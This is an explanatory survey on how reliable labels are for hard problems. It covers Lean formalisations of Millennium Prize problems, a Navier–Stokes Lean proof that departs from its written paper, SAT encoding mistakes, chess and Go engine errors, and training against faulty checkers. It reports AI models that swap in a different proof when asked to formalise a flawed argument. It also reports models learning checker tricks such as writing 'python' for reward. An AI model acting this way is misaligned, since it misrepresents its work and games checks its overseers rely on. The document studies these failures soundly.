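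In January 2026 somebody claimed to have solved the problem using formal statements from the same project. Tomas Skrivan thought those statements were still wrong, for example because they made a solution's end time a real number. Real numbers are finite, but the prize problem asks about solutions that last forever. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes a collection that now records the status of each statement and marks two, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, as incomplete and "not a valid target".

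Wrong statements matter more for hard problems, because a prover is more likely to succeed on statements that are accidentally easy. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 formal statements are trivial by mistake, and that a prover can prove all of these but only 10% of the other 960. Then 40 of its 136 accepted proofs, or 29%, are for the wrong statement, although only 4% of all statements are faulty. If the problems are so hard that it can prove only 1% of the other 960, the share rises to about 80%. A surprising success on a formalised open problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement.

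Labels without formal proofs are no safer. Specialists supplied FrontierMath's answers without machine-checked proofs, and Epoch AI's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors may not have changed an answer, so this figure, like the one for MiniF2F, is not a label error rate. A formal proof would have caught a specialist's calculation error, but not a badly worded question.

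A formal proof leaves people much less to check. A reviewer can look for mistakes in a Lean theorem's statement by reading it and the definitions it uses, without redoing the weeks of research that checking a FrontierMath answer may require.

### Ways to check a statement

Researchers can also use Lean for part of this work. They can prove that some object satisfies all the assumptions, which would have exposed the typo about f and g. They can prove that the statement gives the right result in cases where the answer is known. If two people formalise the same question separately, Lean can check a proof that the two versions are equivalent, which catches any slip that only one of them made.

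Another idea is to have an AI model translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody then has to establish that the back-translation is faithful, which is the same problem in reverse. They are right in principle, but the comparison would still expose many careless errors.

They also argue that no AI system can translate all mathematics faithfully. A textbook could contain a long list of polynomial equations and, for each, define N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution. A faithful translator should refuse when N doesn't exist. Even a machine that could tell whether any given computer search ever ends could not always decide whether N exists. It could check whether the equation has a solution for one particular n, but if there is a solution for every n, it would have to keep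 checking forever.

The argument concerns all possible equations. A cautious translator can skip any definition whose object it has not proved to exist. It would then skip some passages that were fine, so the theorem implies lost coverage rather than a minimum number of wrong labels.

### Errors in SAT encodings

Most interesting questions are not first stated as formulas, so someone has to translate them, usually with a script. In the two-colour Schur problem, each number from 1 to n gets one of two colours, and no a + b = c may have a, b and c all in the same colour. This is possible for n = 4 but not for n = 5.

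Suppose the script that writes the formula for n = 5 omits the cases where a and b are equal, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The formula now has a solution, with 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue. The checker confirms the assignment, and the label is "yes" when the right answer is "no". An off-by-one error can cause the opposite mistake. If the script is meant to handle n = 4 but writes the conditions for numbers up to 5, the solver produces a valid proof of "no" when the right answer is "yes".

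If the formula omits a condition, the answer can come out as "yes" when it should be "no". This error is easy to catch, because anyone can read the colouring off the assignment and test it against the original question, where it fails at once on 1 + 1 = 2. An extra condition can produce a wrong "no", which comes with no colouring to test. To trust a "no", a researcher needs an argument that every genuine solution to the original question would satisfy the formula.

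Lean can check that argument. Bernardo Subercaseaux, Marijn Heule and colleagues did this in 2024 for the empty hexagon number. This is the smallest number of points in a plane, no three on a line, that guarantees some six form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Mark Overmars had found 29 points without such a hexagon. Heule and Manfred Scheucher then used a SAT solver, running for 17,300 hours of processor time, to show that 30 points always contain one.

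The SAT formula for the empty hexagon problem contains no coordinates. Roughly, it has a variable for every three points, which records whether the path from the leftmost to the rightmost turns left or right at the middle one. It also uses shortcuts that assume, without loss of generality, that the points are arranged in a convenient way. If one of those shortcuts had excluded a possible arrangement, the solver might have found the formula unsatisfiable only because that arrangement was missing. In Lean, Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that any 30 points without an empty hexagon would give an assignment that satisfies the formula. Their theorem takes the solver's result as an assumption, which ordinary SAT certificates can support. A reader then has to check a short definition of an empty convex hexagon instead of a huge list of clauses.

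### The Navier–Stokes proof

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The official problem description lists four statements to prove, labelled A to D. A and B are that smooth solutions always exist, in unlimited space and in periodically repeating space respectively, while C and D are that they sometimes break down.

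On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of C and D. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then produced and verified a Lean version in 17 hours. OpenAI said it does not intend to claim the prize.

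Mathematicians found the 166-page paper nearly unreadable. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University as saying that it "is not written for humans". He added that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree on that basis that the result was correct. Howlett (2026) wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". It is unclear whether "its" refers to the theorem or the 166 pages, and the difference turned out to matter.

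A month later Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean code does not follow the paper. They explain how this can happen with a much simpler example, the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong argument for it, that p has −1 as a double root and 1 as a single root, so that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that both factors are nonnegative. Neither step is right. At x = 0 the proposed product is −1, but p(0) = 1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)², which has a nonnegative factor and a square, so the claim itself is true.

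Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect argument and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof. It instead returned a proof with the correct factorisation, which compiled. A reader who knew only that "the proof has been verified in Lean" would have concluded that the incorrect argument was sound.

Nothing in the procedure discourages the model from replacing the written argument with a different one. The model revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and Lean has no access to the written argument. The model must replace a wrong argument to succeed, and it may also replace a correct one with something easier to write in Lean.

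This also affects how researchers can use Lean to grade an AI model. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs in ordinary language, and 60 are right. A second model translates them all into Lean and repairs half of the wrong ones. Lean accepts 80, and the first model gets credit for 20 proofs that the translator repaired. Researchers can avoid this by having the model under test write the Lean proofs.

### One more derivative

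The clearest mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code concerns Lemma 8.6. The lemma solves Nφ = F on a square whose opposite edges are joined, where N is a derivative in a fixed slanted direction. The paper bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorems use derivatives up to order m + 5.

The paper's number comes from splitting F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. I write q for 1 + |k| and ignore constant factors.

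1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave of frequency k has a size of at most q^−(m+4).
2. Solving the equation divides each wave by a number that can be as small as 1/q. The wave in φ can therefore be as large as q^−(m+3).
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to q^m, which leaves q^−3.
4. Around q waves have frequencies of about that size, so together they contribute q × q^−3 = 1/q². Adding this up over q = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a finite total.

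With m + 3 derivatives the sum would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite, so this method needs at least four extra derivatives. The Lean proof uses five, one for the division and four for a general-purpose lemma that always uses that many. Its estimate is weaker because it has to control more derivatives of F to reach the same conclusion.

This doesn't affect the main theorem, because Lean also checked that the later steps of the Lean proof work with the weaker estimate. Lean never checked the paper's estimate, though. The short calculation above gives no reason to think that estimate is false, but a reader has to rely on the calculation and not on the certificate.

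Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in the paper's proof that two solutions of the same problem must agree. One step bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean proof applies a different inequality, so its bound also depends on how fast that difference varies from place to place. The Lean bound holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment. Neither bound can simply replace the other in the argument.

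According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two mismatches in under four minutes, but only after the researchers named the passage and told it what worried them. Based on a preliminary look, Bastounis and colleagues expect similar differences in OpenAI's separate proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

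### The theorem and the written argument

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, but they say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. The Lean proof does not by itself show that the written argument is right.

A Lean proof shows that the theorem is true if the kernel checked it correctly and the statement at the top of the file faithfully expresses the theorem. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description of the published code, the main statement is that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. That matches C, but readers have to confirm that the Lean definitions of "smooth solution" and "energy" match too.

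Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* contains separately written Lean versions of A to D that can be used for comparison, with notes on how each choice follows the official text. For example, the official equations apply at time 0 and later, so the formal version uses a derivative that depends only on the current and later times. Lean's ordinary derivative also depends on earlier times and defaults to 0 where no derivative exists, so using it could change the equation at time 0 without warning.

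The kernel is a smaller worry here. The Lean Kernel Arena now includes OpenAI's proof among its tests as a valid proof that checkers should accept. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* shows that one checker declined to process it, which is a gap in that checker's coverage.

Human readers still have to judge whether the written argument is right. The Lean proof gives some indirect support, since an argument for a true theorem is more likely to be right than an argument for a false one, and parts of the two proofs correspond. But the polynomial example shows that a wrong argument can come with a valid certificate.

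Those who responded to the finding mostly accept this division. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the Cambridge team, thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy and said its models may have found two distinct proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, complained that the AI companies do only one part of the job.

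OpenAI has a fair point that people who formalise proofs by hand also change lemmas when another version is easier to write in Lean. "Mistranslation" is too harsh for such a change if nobody presents the code as a check of the text. But according to its description, the repository contains formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, and Lemma 8.6 is one of those results.

By late November 2026 nobody had reported an error in the theorem, and attention had moved to a stronger claim. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Their result depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*.

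On the same day Alpöge published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. He had produced it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines and comes with only a four-page note, parts of which he says he is not expert enough to explain. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it, and all of them accepted it. As Hindustan Times points out, somebody still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the real problem, and at the time nobody outside the two teams had reported doing so for either proof. For the Riemann hypothesis this should be quick, since it takes only a few lines to state once Lean has a definition of the zeta function. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* overlooks this step when it concludes that the proof can only be wrong if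 all of the checkers have unnoticed bugs.

The Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven, shows that a correct proof can answer less than the intended question. Solving it requires proving that a theory underlying particle physics exists mathematically and has a property called a mass gap. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved existence, which it described as part of the problem, and gave a 1,147-page proof to a committee of physicists. The committee later released the Lean code but kept the text private.

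The physicist Peter Woit, a harsh critic of the episode, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only what specialists call weak existence. The official problem description specifically excludes this as a solution to the existence part unless further properties of the theory are also proved. Woit disputes whether the theorem is the one the prize asks for, not the Lean check itself.

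### Manuscripts with and without Lean proofs

In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten research problems, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalised each argument. Only about a third of the solutions released in October came with a Lean proof.

| October release | With Lean proof | Without Lean proof |
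|---|---|---|
| Problems | 127 | 245 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn so far | 0 | 3 |
| What readers must check to know whether the theorem is true | the formal statement and its definitions | the whole written argument |
| What readers must check to know whether the written argument is right | the whole written argument | the whole written argument |

The withdrawals fit the idea that Lean proofs filter out false results, but three cases are weak evidence. If the three withdrawals concerned different problems and errors were equally common in both groups, all three would still fall among the problems without Lean proofs about 28% of the time (245/372 × 244/371 × 243/370). OpenAI may also have formalised the results it was surest of, or those easiest to write in Lean, in which case the group with Lean proofs would have had fewer errors from the start.

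Withdrawals also undercount errors in both groups, because somebody has to find a mistake before OpenAI can withdraw the paper. Readers have a strong reason to look for mistakes in the papers without Lean proofs, since a mistake in the argument leaves the result in doubt. A manuscript with a Lean proof could contain reasoning as wrong as the bad factorisation of p(x), and the theorem would still hold.

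## Experiments with engine labels and imperfect checkers

A chess engine gives no evidence for its verdicts, but researchers can check them against a tablebase in positions with few pieces. These checks come closest to measuring ε for engine labels. The error rates depend heavily on how long the engine searches and how many pieces are on the board.

### Chess engines against tablebases

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, and a search to look ahead. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested it on 20.6 million four-piece positions where at least one move would give away a win or a draw, and counted a mistake whenever Leela played such a move. Leela made 47,581 mistakes using only its network, and 714 with 400 steps of search per move. With the same search, it made no mistakes in three-piece positions.

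For a master's thesis, Haque (2021) also sampled 830,716 positions from a five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. The table gives the percentage of moves that were mistakes:

| Search steps per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces (one ending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092 | 0.2306 | 1.8573 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.0857 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0516 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0278 |

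The extra piece may not explain the whole jump, because Haque chose a five-piece ending known to contain difficult positions. Mistakes that remain after a search also tend to occur in hard positions. In queen against rook, Leela with 400 search steps made mistakes only where checkmate, or the punishment for a losing move, was many moves away.

Longer searches usually help, but Haque found a five-piece position where Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 steps and then switched to moves that only draw. It didn't return to a winning move until after 80,187 steps. A researcher who checked the answer by comparing searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 steps would have got the same wrong move three times.

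*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested Stockfish, the engine most researchers use for labels, as well as Leela. It limited Stockfish to a rating of 2850, well below full strength. Without search, Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela's. Stockfish's error rate in drawn positions was 0.08% for queen and bishop against pawn but 9.6% for queen against rook, so the error rate in one ending is a poor guide to the rate in another. In the four endings where the paper also tested the engines with a search of 400 positions, both made far fewer mistakes than they did without search.

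All these rates are for moves, but many labels would record whether a position is won, drawn or lost. An engine can rate a won position as roughly equal and still play the winning move, because it only has to rank that move above the others. Haque and colleagues left the accuracy of Leela's position estimates for future work. They also excluded lost positions and those where every move gives the same result, and an engine could misjudge these too. Their figures are therefore more relevant to tests of finding the best move than to tests of judging who wins.

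Even a strong Go engine can give a wrong verdict. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared the program KataGo with an exact solver on endgame puzzles that split into independent regions. In one puzzle White has a single winning move, but KataGo's estimate of White's chance of winning never rose above 40%, even after a very long search. A label taken from KataGo would have been "loss" instead of "win". The success rate of KataGo's strongest network on these puzzles rose and then fell as the search grew, so more search did not reliably help. Such failures are probably rarer in ordinary games because some of the puzzles are deliberately hard.

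### Why endgame rates may not hold in the middlegame

Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, point out that nobody can measure how close engines come to perfect play in openings and middlegames, because perfect play there is unknown. They do have evidence that the engines are imperfect, because when a strong engine plays itself, White wins some games and Black wins others. If both sides played perfectly, every game from the same starting position would have the same result, so some of these games must contain mistakes.

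Extrapolating from the endgame doesn't work either. At 1,600 steps, Leela's error rate is about 70 times higher in the five-piece ending than in the four-piece ones. If the rate rose 70-fold with each further piece, it would be 1.9% with six pieces and over 100% with seven.

It is even uncertain whether engines are more reliable in endings or in middlegames. With few pieces on the board, a search can often reach checkmate or an obvious draw, while in a crowded middlegame it has to stop at estimates. But some endings are very hard. The longest win in Haque's five-piece ending takes 131 moves to reach checkmate, counting both players' moves separately. Many middlegames are easy, such as those where one side has lost its queen for nothing. An engine might have a lower average error rate in the middlegame and still be unreliable in the positions that matter.

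Exact answers now extend slightly beyond the seven-piece tables. The chess site Lichess describes a partial eight-piece table for endings that contain a pair of opposing pawns. Slightly more than half of the eight-piece endings its users reached in 2025 contain such a pair. An audit can therefore include some eight-piece positions, but these are far from a middlegame with 25 pieces.

Researchers can find some engine errors without knowing the right answer. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning, so the engine's estimates before and after the move should agree. A mirror image of a position (without castling rights) should also get the same estimate. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied such tests to Leela on 400,000 positions from real games. It also rotated and reflected 200,000 artificial positions without pawns. Leela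 sometimes gave opposing verdicts on equivalent boards, so at least one of the verdicts must be wrong. Passing these tests is only weak evidence that an engine is right, because it can make the same mistake before and after a forced move.

Leela also has known weak spots. *Chess AI* (2021) gave it a composed puzzle in which the player to move can force checkmate. After examining 60 million positions, Leela still rated every move as almost certainly losing, because it had devoted only 7.4% of the search to the move that starts the mating sequence. *Impartial Games* (2022) discusses positions where Leela struggles to find the winning move because the result depends on parity (whether some number is odd or even), as in the game of nim. Husna and Müller cite work in which Wang and colleagues trained opponents to exploit KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo used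 search.

### Chess puzzles in generalization experiments

Schwarzschild and colleagues studied easy-to-hard generalization in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021). Their networks repeat the same block of layers, so a trained network can run for longer on a harder problem. They trained the networks on short strings of bits, small mazes and the easiest 600,000 chess puzzles from Lichess, then tested them on longer strings, larger mazes and harder puzzles. Extra repetitions improved the results on all three tasks.

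The labels for the three tasks were not equally reliable. In the bit-string task, the network reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which a few lines of code can compute for a string of any length. Anyone can check a maze solution by tracing the path. For chess, the label is the move that Lichess lists as the solution. Lichess makes its puzzles by running Stockfish on positions from its users' games and keeping those with one clearly best continuation, so the label is an engine verdict, which the experiment used as the correct answer.

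These labels are probably much better than engine verdicts on arbitrary positions, because Lichess discards positions where the engine rates several moves as good. Some puzzles also end in a short forced checkmate, which a simple program could confirm by trying every defence. The difficulty ratings come from how often people solve each puzzle, so a "hard" puzzle is one that chess players often fail, not one beyond human ability.

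Exact labels also make it easy to create much harder tests. In a 2022 follow-up, Bansal and colleagues changed the networks so that extra repetitions no longer spoiled a correct answer. After training on strings of 32 bits, the new networks handled strings of 512 bits. The researchers could make the strings as long as they liked, because finding the right answer for a longer string takes almost no computation.

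Burns and colleagues used the same source of chess puzzles in their 2023 weak-to-strong experiments and asked models for the first move of each solution. The results were worse than on language tasks. The student recovered almost none of the performance gap when the supervisor was very small, and more than 40% when the two were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Passing the labels through a chain of models of increasing size improved the results.

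Stockfish supplied both the training solutions for the models that set the ceiling and the test solutions, so the ceiling may be overstated, as in the earlier example. That alone is unlikely to explain near-zero recovery, since a considerable share of the labels would have to be wrong to hide a large improvement.

More recent chess tests also rely on Stockfish's estimates. *LLM CHESS* (2025) grades language models' moves with a search 20 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, and calls a move a blunder if it lowers the estimated chance of winning by 30 percentage points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests whether language models evaluate positions accurately and takes Stockfish's estimate at depth 10 as the right answer for most positions. It excludes positions with a forced checkmate from four of its test sets, although an engine's verdict is easiest to turn into a certificate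 in those positions.

SAT formulas allow a similar test with checkable answers. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), Daniel Selsam and his colleagues trained a neural network called NeuroSAT on random formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The only label for each formula was whether it had a solution. When run for longer, the network solved formulas with up to 200 variables, as well as formulas that encode puzzles about graphs. The researchers could often read a satisfying assignment out of the network's internal state and check it, which gave those "yes" answers a certificate, but the network provided no such evidence for a "no".

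Conventional solvers can easily settle formulas of this size, so NeuroSAT's test didn't go beyond known answers. But the same design would work with much larger formulas, using the assignments and LRAT proofs that modern solvers produce.

### Training against a faulty checker

Labels also matter in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that a checker accepts more likely. The checker can be a comparison with an answer key, a set of software tests, Lean or a chess engine. Several experiments in 2026 measured the effects of checker errors.

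Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, choosing new ones to reverse throughout training. Their best result stayed within two points of error-free training when up to 15% of groups of attempts had their verdicts reversed, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. Reversing individual verdicts did more damage, lowering the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points at a rate of 10%.

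Random errors do limited harm because right answers still earn more reward on average. If the checker reverses each verdict with a probability of 15%, it accepts 85% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, and the model learns the same thing more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) generalizes this using J, the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which here is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The model learns at a reduced speed when J is positive, learns nothing when J is zero, and learns to give wrong answers when J is negative. Experiments on programming tasks found the same turning point at zero.

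The theory doesn't fully explain the experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe. One model scored 72% on a mathematics test when the checker reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, and 76% when it made no errors. Another model collapsed at 30% reversed verdicts, although J is still 0.4 there. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that one well-known robustness result arose because many of the supposedly wrong labels were right. Experiments on wrong labels therefore need a reliable way to tell which labels are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the labels in one set built from a model's wrong answers were correct, mostly because of gaps in the answer key or failed comparisons.

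More training doesn't average out an error that a checker makes every time. Suppose a model trying to solve a programming task writes a particular wrong program in 40% of its attempts and a right one in 20%. If the tests always accept the wrong program, both programs earn the same reward, and the model receives it twice as often for the wrong one.

A checker's repeated errors do the most damage when one trick works on every problem. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the feature was opening with "Certainly", the share stalled at 64.3%. Models did not adopt a trick that worked only half the time, because it brought too little reward compared with a right answer.

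Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of naturally occurring, repeated checker errors. MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and these consistently accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained two copies of the same small model on 250 of these tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing a larger set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds, and fixed the main hypotheses and the margin for a harmful effect (1.5 points) in advance.

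After 400 training steps, the model trained on the larger set of tests was 0.20 points better on 292 new tasks than the model trained on the weak tests, and the 95% upper bound on its advantage was 0.75 points. The model trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training, but this didn't correspond to any gain in ability. On the training tasks where a check before training had found weak tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% elsewhere. Some of these programs were right and had failed because of faults in the larger set. Zhang audited all 2,821 of them and classed about half as definitely wrong.

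The weak tests seem to have done little harm because the model had no general trick to learn. Each wrong program passed only its own task's tests, and the untrained model already made many of the same mistakes. Wrong programs didn't become a larger share of the rewarded programs during training, even in a follow-up that trained two other models for 800 steps. The result applies to models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Larger models, or models trained for much longer, might find patterns in the tests' weaknesses that these models missed.

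With fixed settings and a single thread, an engine gives the same wrong verdict on a position each time. If its mistakes are scattered, a student may learn few of them, as in Zhang's experiment. But if the engine consistently overrates some recognisable kind of position, a model that gets its rewards from the engine could learn to aim for such positions, as Egashira and colleagues' models learned to write "python".

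Checkers can also become less reliable as problems get harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker that works without an answer key wrongly rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A model that had generalized well would have seemed to fail on the hard problems. Formal proofs don't remove every checking error. One system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them was right about only 84.5% of the answers it accepted.

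### Which answers to check

Exact answers are often hard to get, so researchers need to decide where to use them. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) studied this choice with a toy task in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. A hidden program applies four operations, such as "add 1" or "square", to a number, and the solver has to find a program with the same outputs. An exact checker runs each candidate program. A learned checker predicts the score from the program's operations without running it.

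They used each checker to pick the best of N candidates. With 2,048 candidates, the program picked by the exact checker matched 83% of the outputs on average. The learned checker's picks improved until N was about 512 and then got worse, down to 10%, because a larger pool was more likely to include a program that scored well for the wrong reasons. In a larger version of the task, a weak learned checker's picks levelled off instead of getting worse. A stronger one's picks kept improving but reached only 59% of the exact checker's result at 4,096 candidates. This experiment is close to a direct comparison of exact and approximate labels, although the toy programs are much simpler than any problem beyond human ability.

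Reddy M and Karmakar then improved the learned checker by adding exact labels, either on random programs or on the programs the checker currently picked as best. On a score for how well the checker's picks hold up as N grows, 150 labels on picked programs gave 0.617 and 1,500 labels on random programs gave 0.595. The labels on picked programs were more useful because they covered programs on which the checker was making serious mistakes.

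The advantage held in the larger version, where 300 such labels beat 3,000 random ones, but not on real Python programs. There, 240 labels on picked programs gave 0.144 and 720 random labels gave 0.170, a difference well within the noise. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that a very weak checker picks programs almost at random, so it learns little from labels on its picks. The method seems to need a checker that is already fairly good, such as a strong chess engine.

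A researcher testing a model on engine labels might therefore compute exact answers only where the model and the engine disagree. This corrects the cases where the model was right and the engine wrong, but it misses the mistakes they share. Suppose the model disagrees with the engine on 80 of 1,000 positions, and exact answers show that the model was right on 10 of them. Its corrected score is 93%. If the model and the engine are both wrong on another 20 positions, its true accuracy is 91%. To measure the engine's error rate, the researcher still needs exact answers for a random sample of positions.

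### The case for engine labels

Without an engine, a crowded middlegame position usually has no label. An engine returns a verdict on every position within seconds, so the test keeps its hardest positions and its full range of difficulty. Certificates leave some problems unlabeled even where they work well. CaDiCaL 3.0 lost 2% of its "no" answers to certification, and in the worst case this loss widens the range of possible results as much as a 1% engine error rate would.

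Engine errors also hardly matter when the measured effect is large. If one model scores 85% on yes/no questions and another scores 70%, and the engine is wrong on 1% of the questions, the true gap is between 13 and 17 points, whichever questions the engine gets wrong. In the earlier example, where the true performance gap recovered was 0.5, a 1% error rate could change the result by at most 0.1. Leela's rate of mistaken moves in Haque's five-piece ending, with 1,600 search steps, was about 36 times lower than 1%. Most engine labels come from much longer searches, although often on harder positions.

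The same reasoning supports using Stockfish to grade language models that blunder often, as *LLM CHESS* does. A model that loses a piece for nothing has made a mistake even if Stockfish's estimate is slightly off. This reasoning is weaker for models close to the engine's strength, because the remaining disagreements are in positions where the engine may be wrong.

Researchers who use engine labels can help readers judge a result by reporting the engine error rate that would overturn it. A gap of 15 points between two models disappears only if the engine is wrong on at least 7.5% of the questions and its mistakes all favour the higher-scoring model. That is hardly plausible in easy endings, but it is more plausible in very hard middlegames, where eight such errors in a group of 100 positions would be enough.
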